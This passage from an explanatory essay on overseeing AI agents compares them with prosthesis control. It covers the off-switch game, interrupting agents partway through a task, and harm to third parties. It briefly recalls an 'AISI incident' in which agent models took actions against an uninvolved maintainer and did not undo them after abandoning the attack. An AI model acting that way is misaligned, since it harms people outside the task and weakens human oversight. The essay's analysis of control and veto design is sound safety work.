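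The agent could fix this by telling the user which code it has. The user could then allow only matching code, for an average of 2 points, and the agent could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that this works whenever the agent can pass on everything it has observed. If it can pass on only part, it may defer even less than with no communication. A slightly more informative approval prompt therefore won't necessarily strengthen the agent's reason to wait, although more communication never lowers the best score the two can reach together.

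### When stopping is safe

An arm can safely stop over an empty table, but in the middle of a lift, safety depends on what the "stop" command does. The eye veto reopened the hand, which is right when the hand has closed by mistake but wrong when it is holding a full cup.

The same problem arises when a software agent stops halfway through moving a database. Stopping also doesn't reverse what an agent has already done. In the replays of the AISI incident, models that gave up the attack typically didn't undo their earlier actions against the maintainer.

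The off-switch game assigns "off" a value of 0. Suppose instead that stopping halfway through reorganizing some files loses 4 points, with the other payoffs as in the folder example. The gain from a perfect veto falls from 3 points to 1.8. If stopping loses 10 points, as many as letting a bad action finish, the gain is zero. The theorem still holds, since it depends only on the difference in value between acting and stopping, but the switch is much less useful. A user who doesn't know how much harm stopping will do may also press the switch at the wrong moment.

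Software designers can often make actions safer to interrupt than prosthesis designers can. Many databases can group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, which makes it safe to stop at any point before the last step. A prosthesis user who stops partway through pouring a kettle can't undo what has already been poured. Grouping changes doesn't help once an agent has sent a message or made a payment, so those actions need a check beforehand.

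### Whose decision it is

The woman with the caregiver alarm was entitled to decide which kind of error she preferred, because she bore most of the risk. Someone who loosens the checks on an AI agent, however, may be accepting risk on behalf of customers, colleagues or strangers.

The off-switch game doesn't capture harm to third parties, because its only human payoff is that of the person with the switch. Suppose an agent proposes a shortcut that gives its user 10 points and takes 50 from a stranger. A perfectly rational, self-interested user allows it, and by the standards of the game the veto has worked.

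The overseer can also have a conflict of interest. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent's user is often also its overseer, trying to get a task done while judging whether each step is safe. A prosthesis user has both roles too, but a bad movement usually defeats their purpose, whereas a harmful shortcut may be the quickest way for an agent's user to finish the task.

A prosthesis can also affect other people, as when a robotic arm spills coffee on a visitor, and many people use agents only on their own files. Those people have nearly the same claim to decide as someone with a prosthesis. People have a right to make some mistakes about their own bodies and belongings, which is a reason for a machine to obey them even when it could choose better. That reason doesn't apply to a manager who approves an agent's decision about somebody else's job application. The manager may still need a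 veto because the agent could be wrong, but the applicant also needs some protection from the manager.

In the AISI incident, the last check was the maintainer's approval, which the code needed before it could enter the project. The maintainer had no part in the test and had never agreed to oversee an AI agent.
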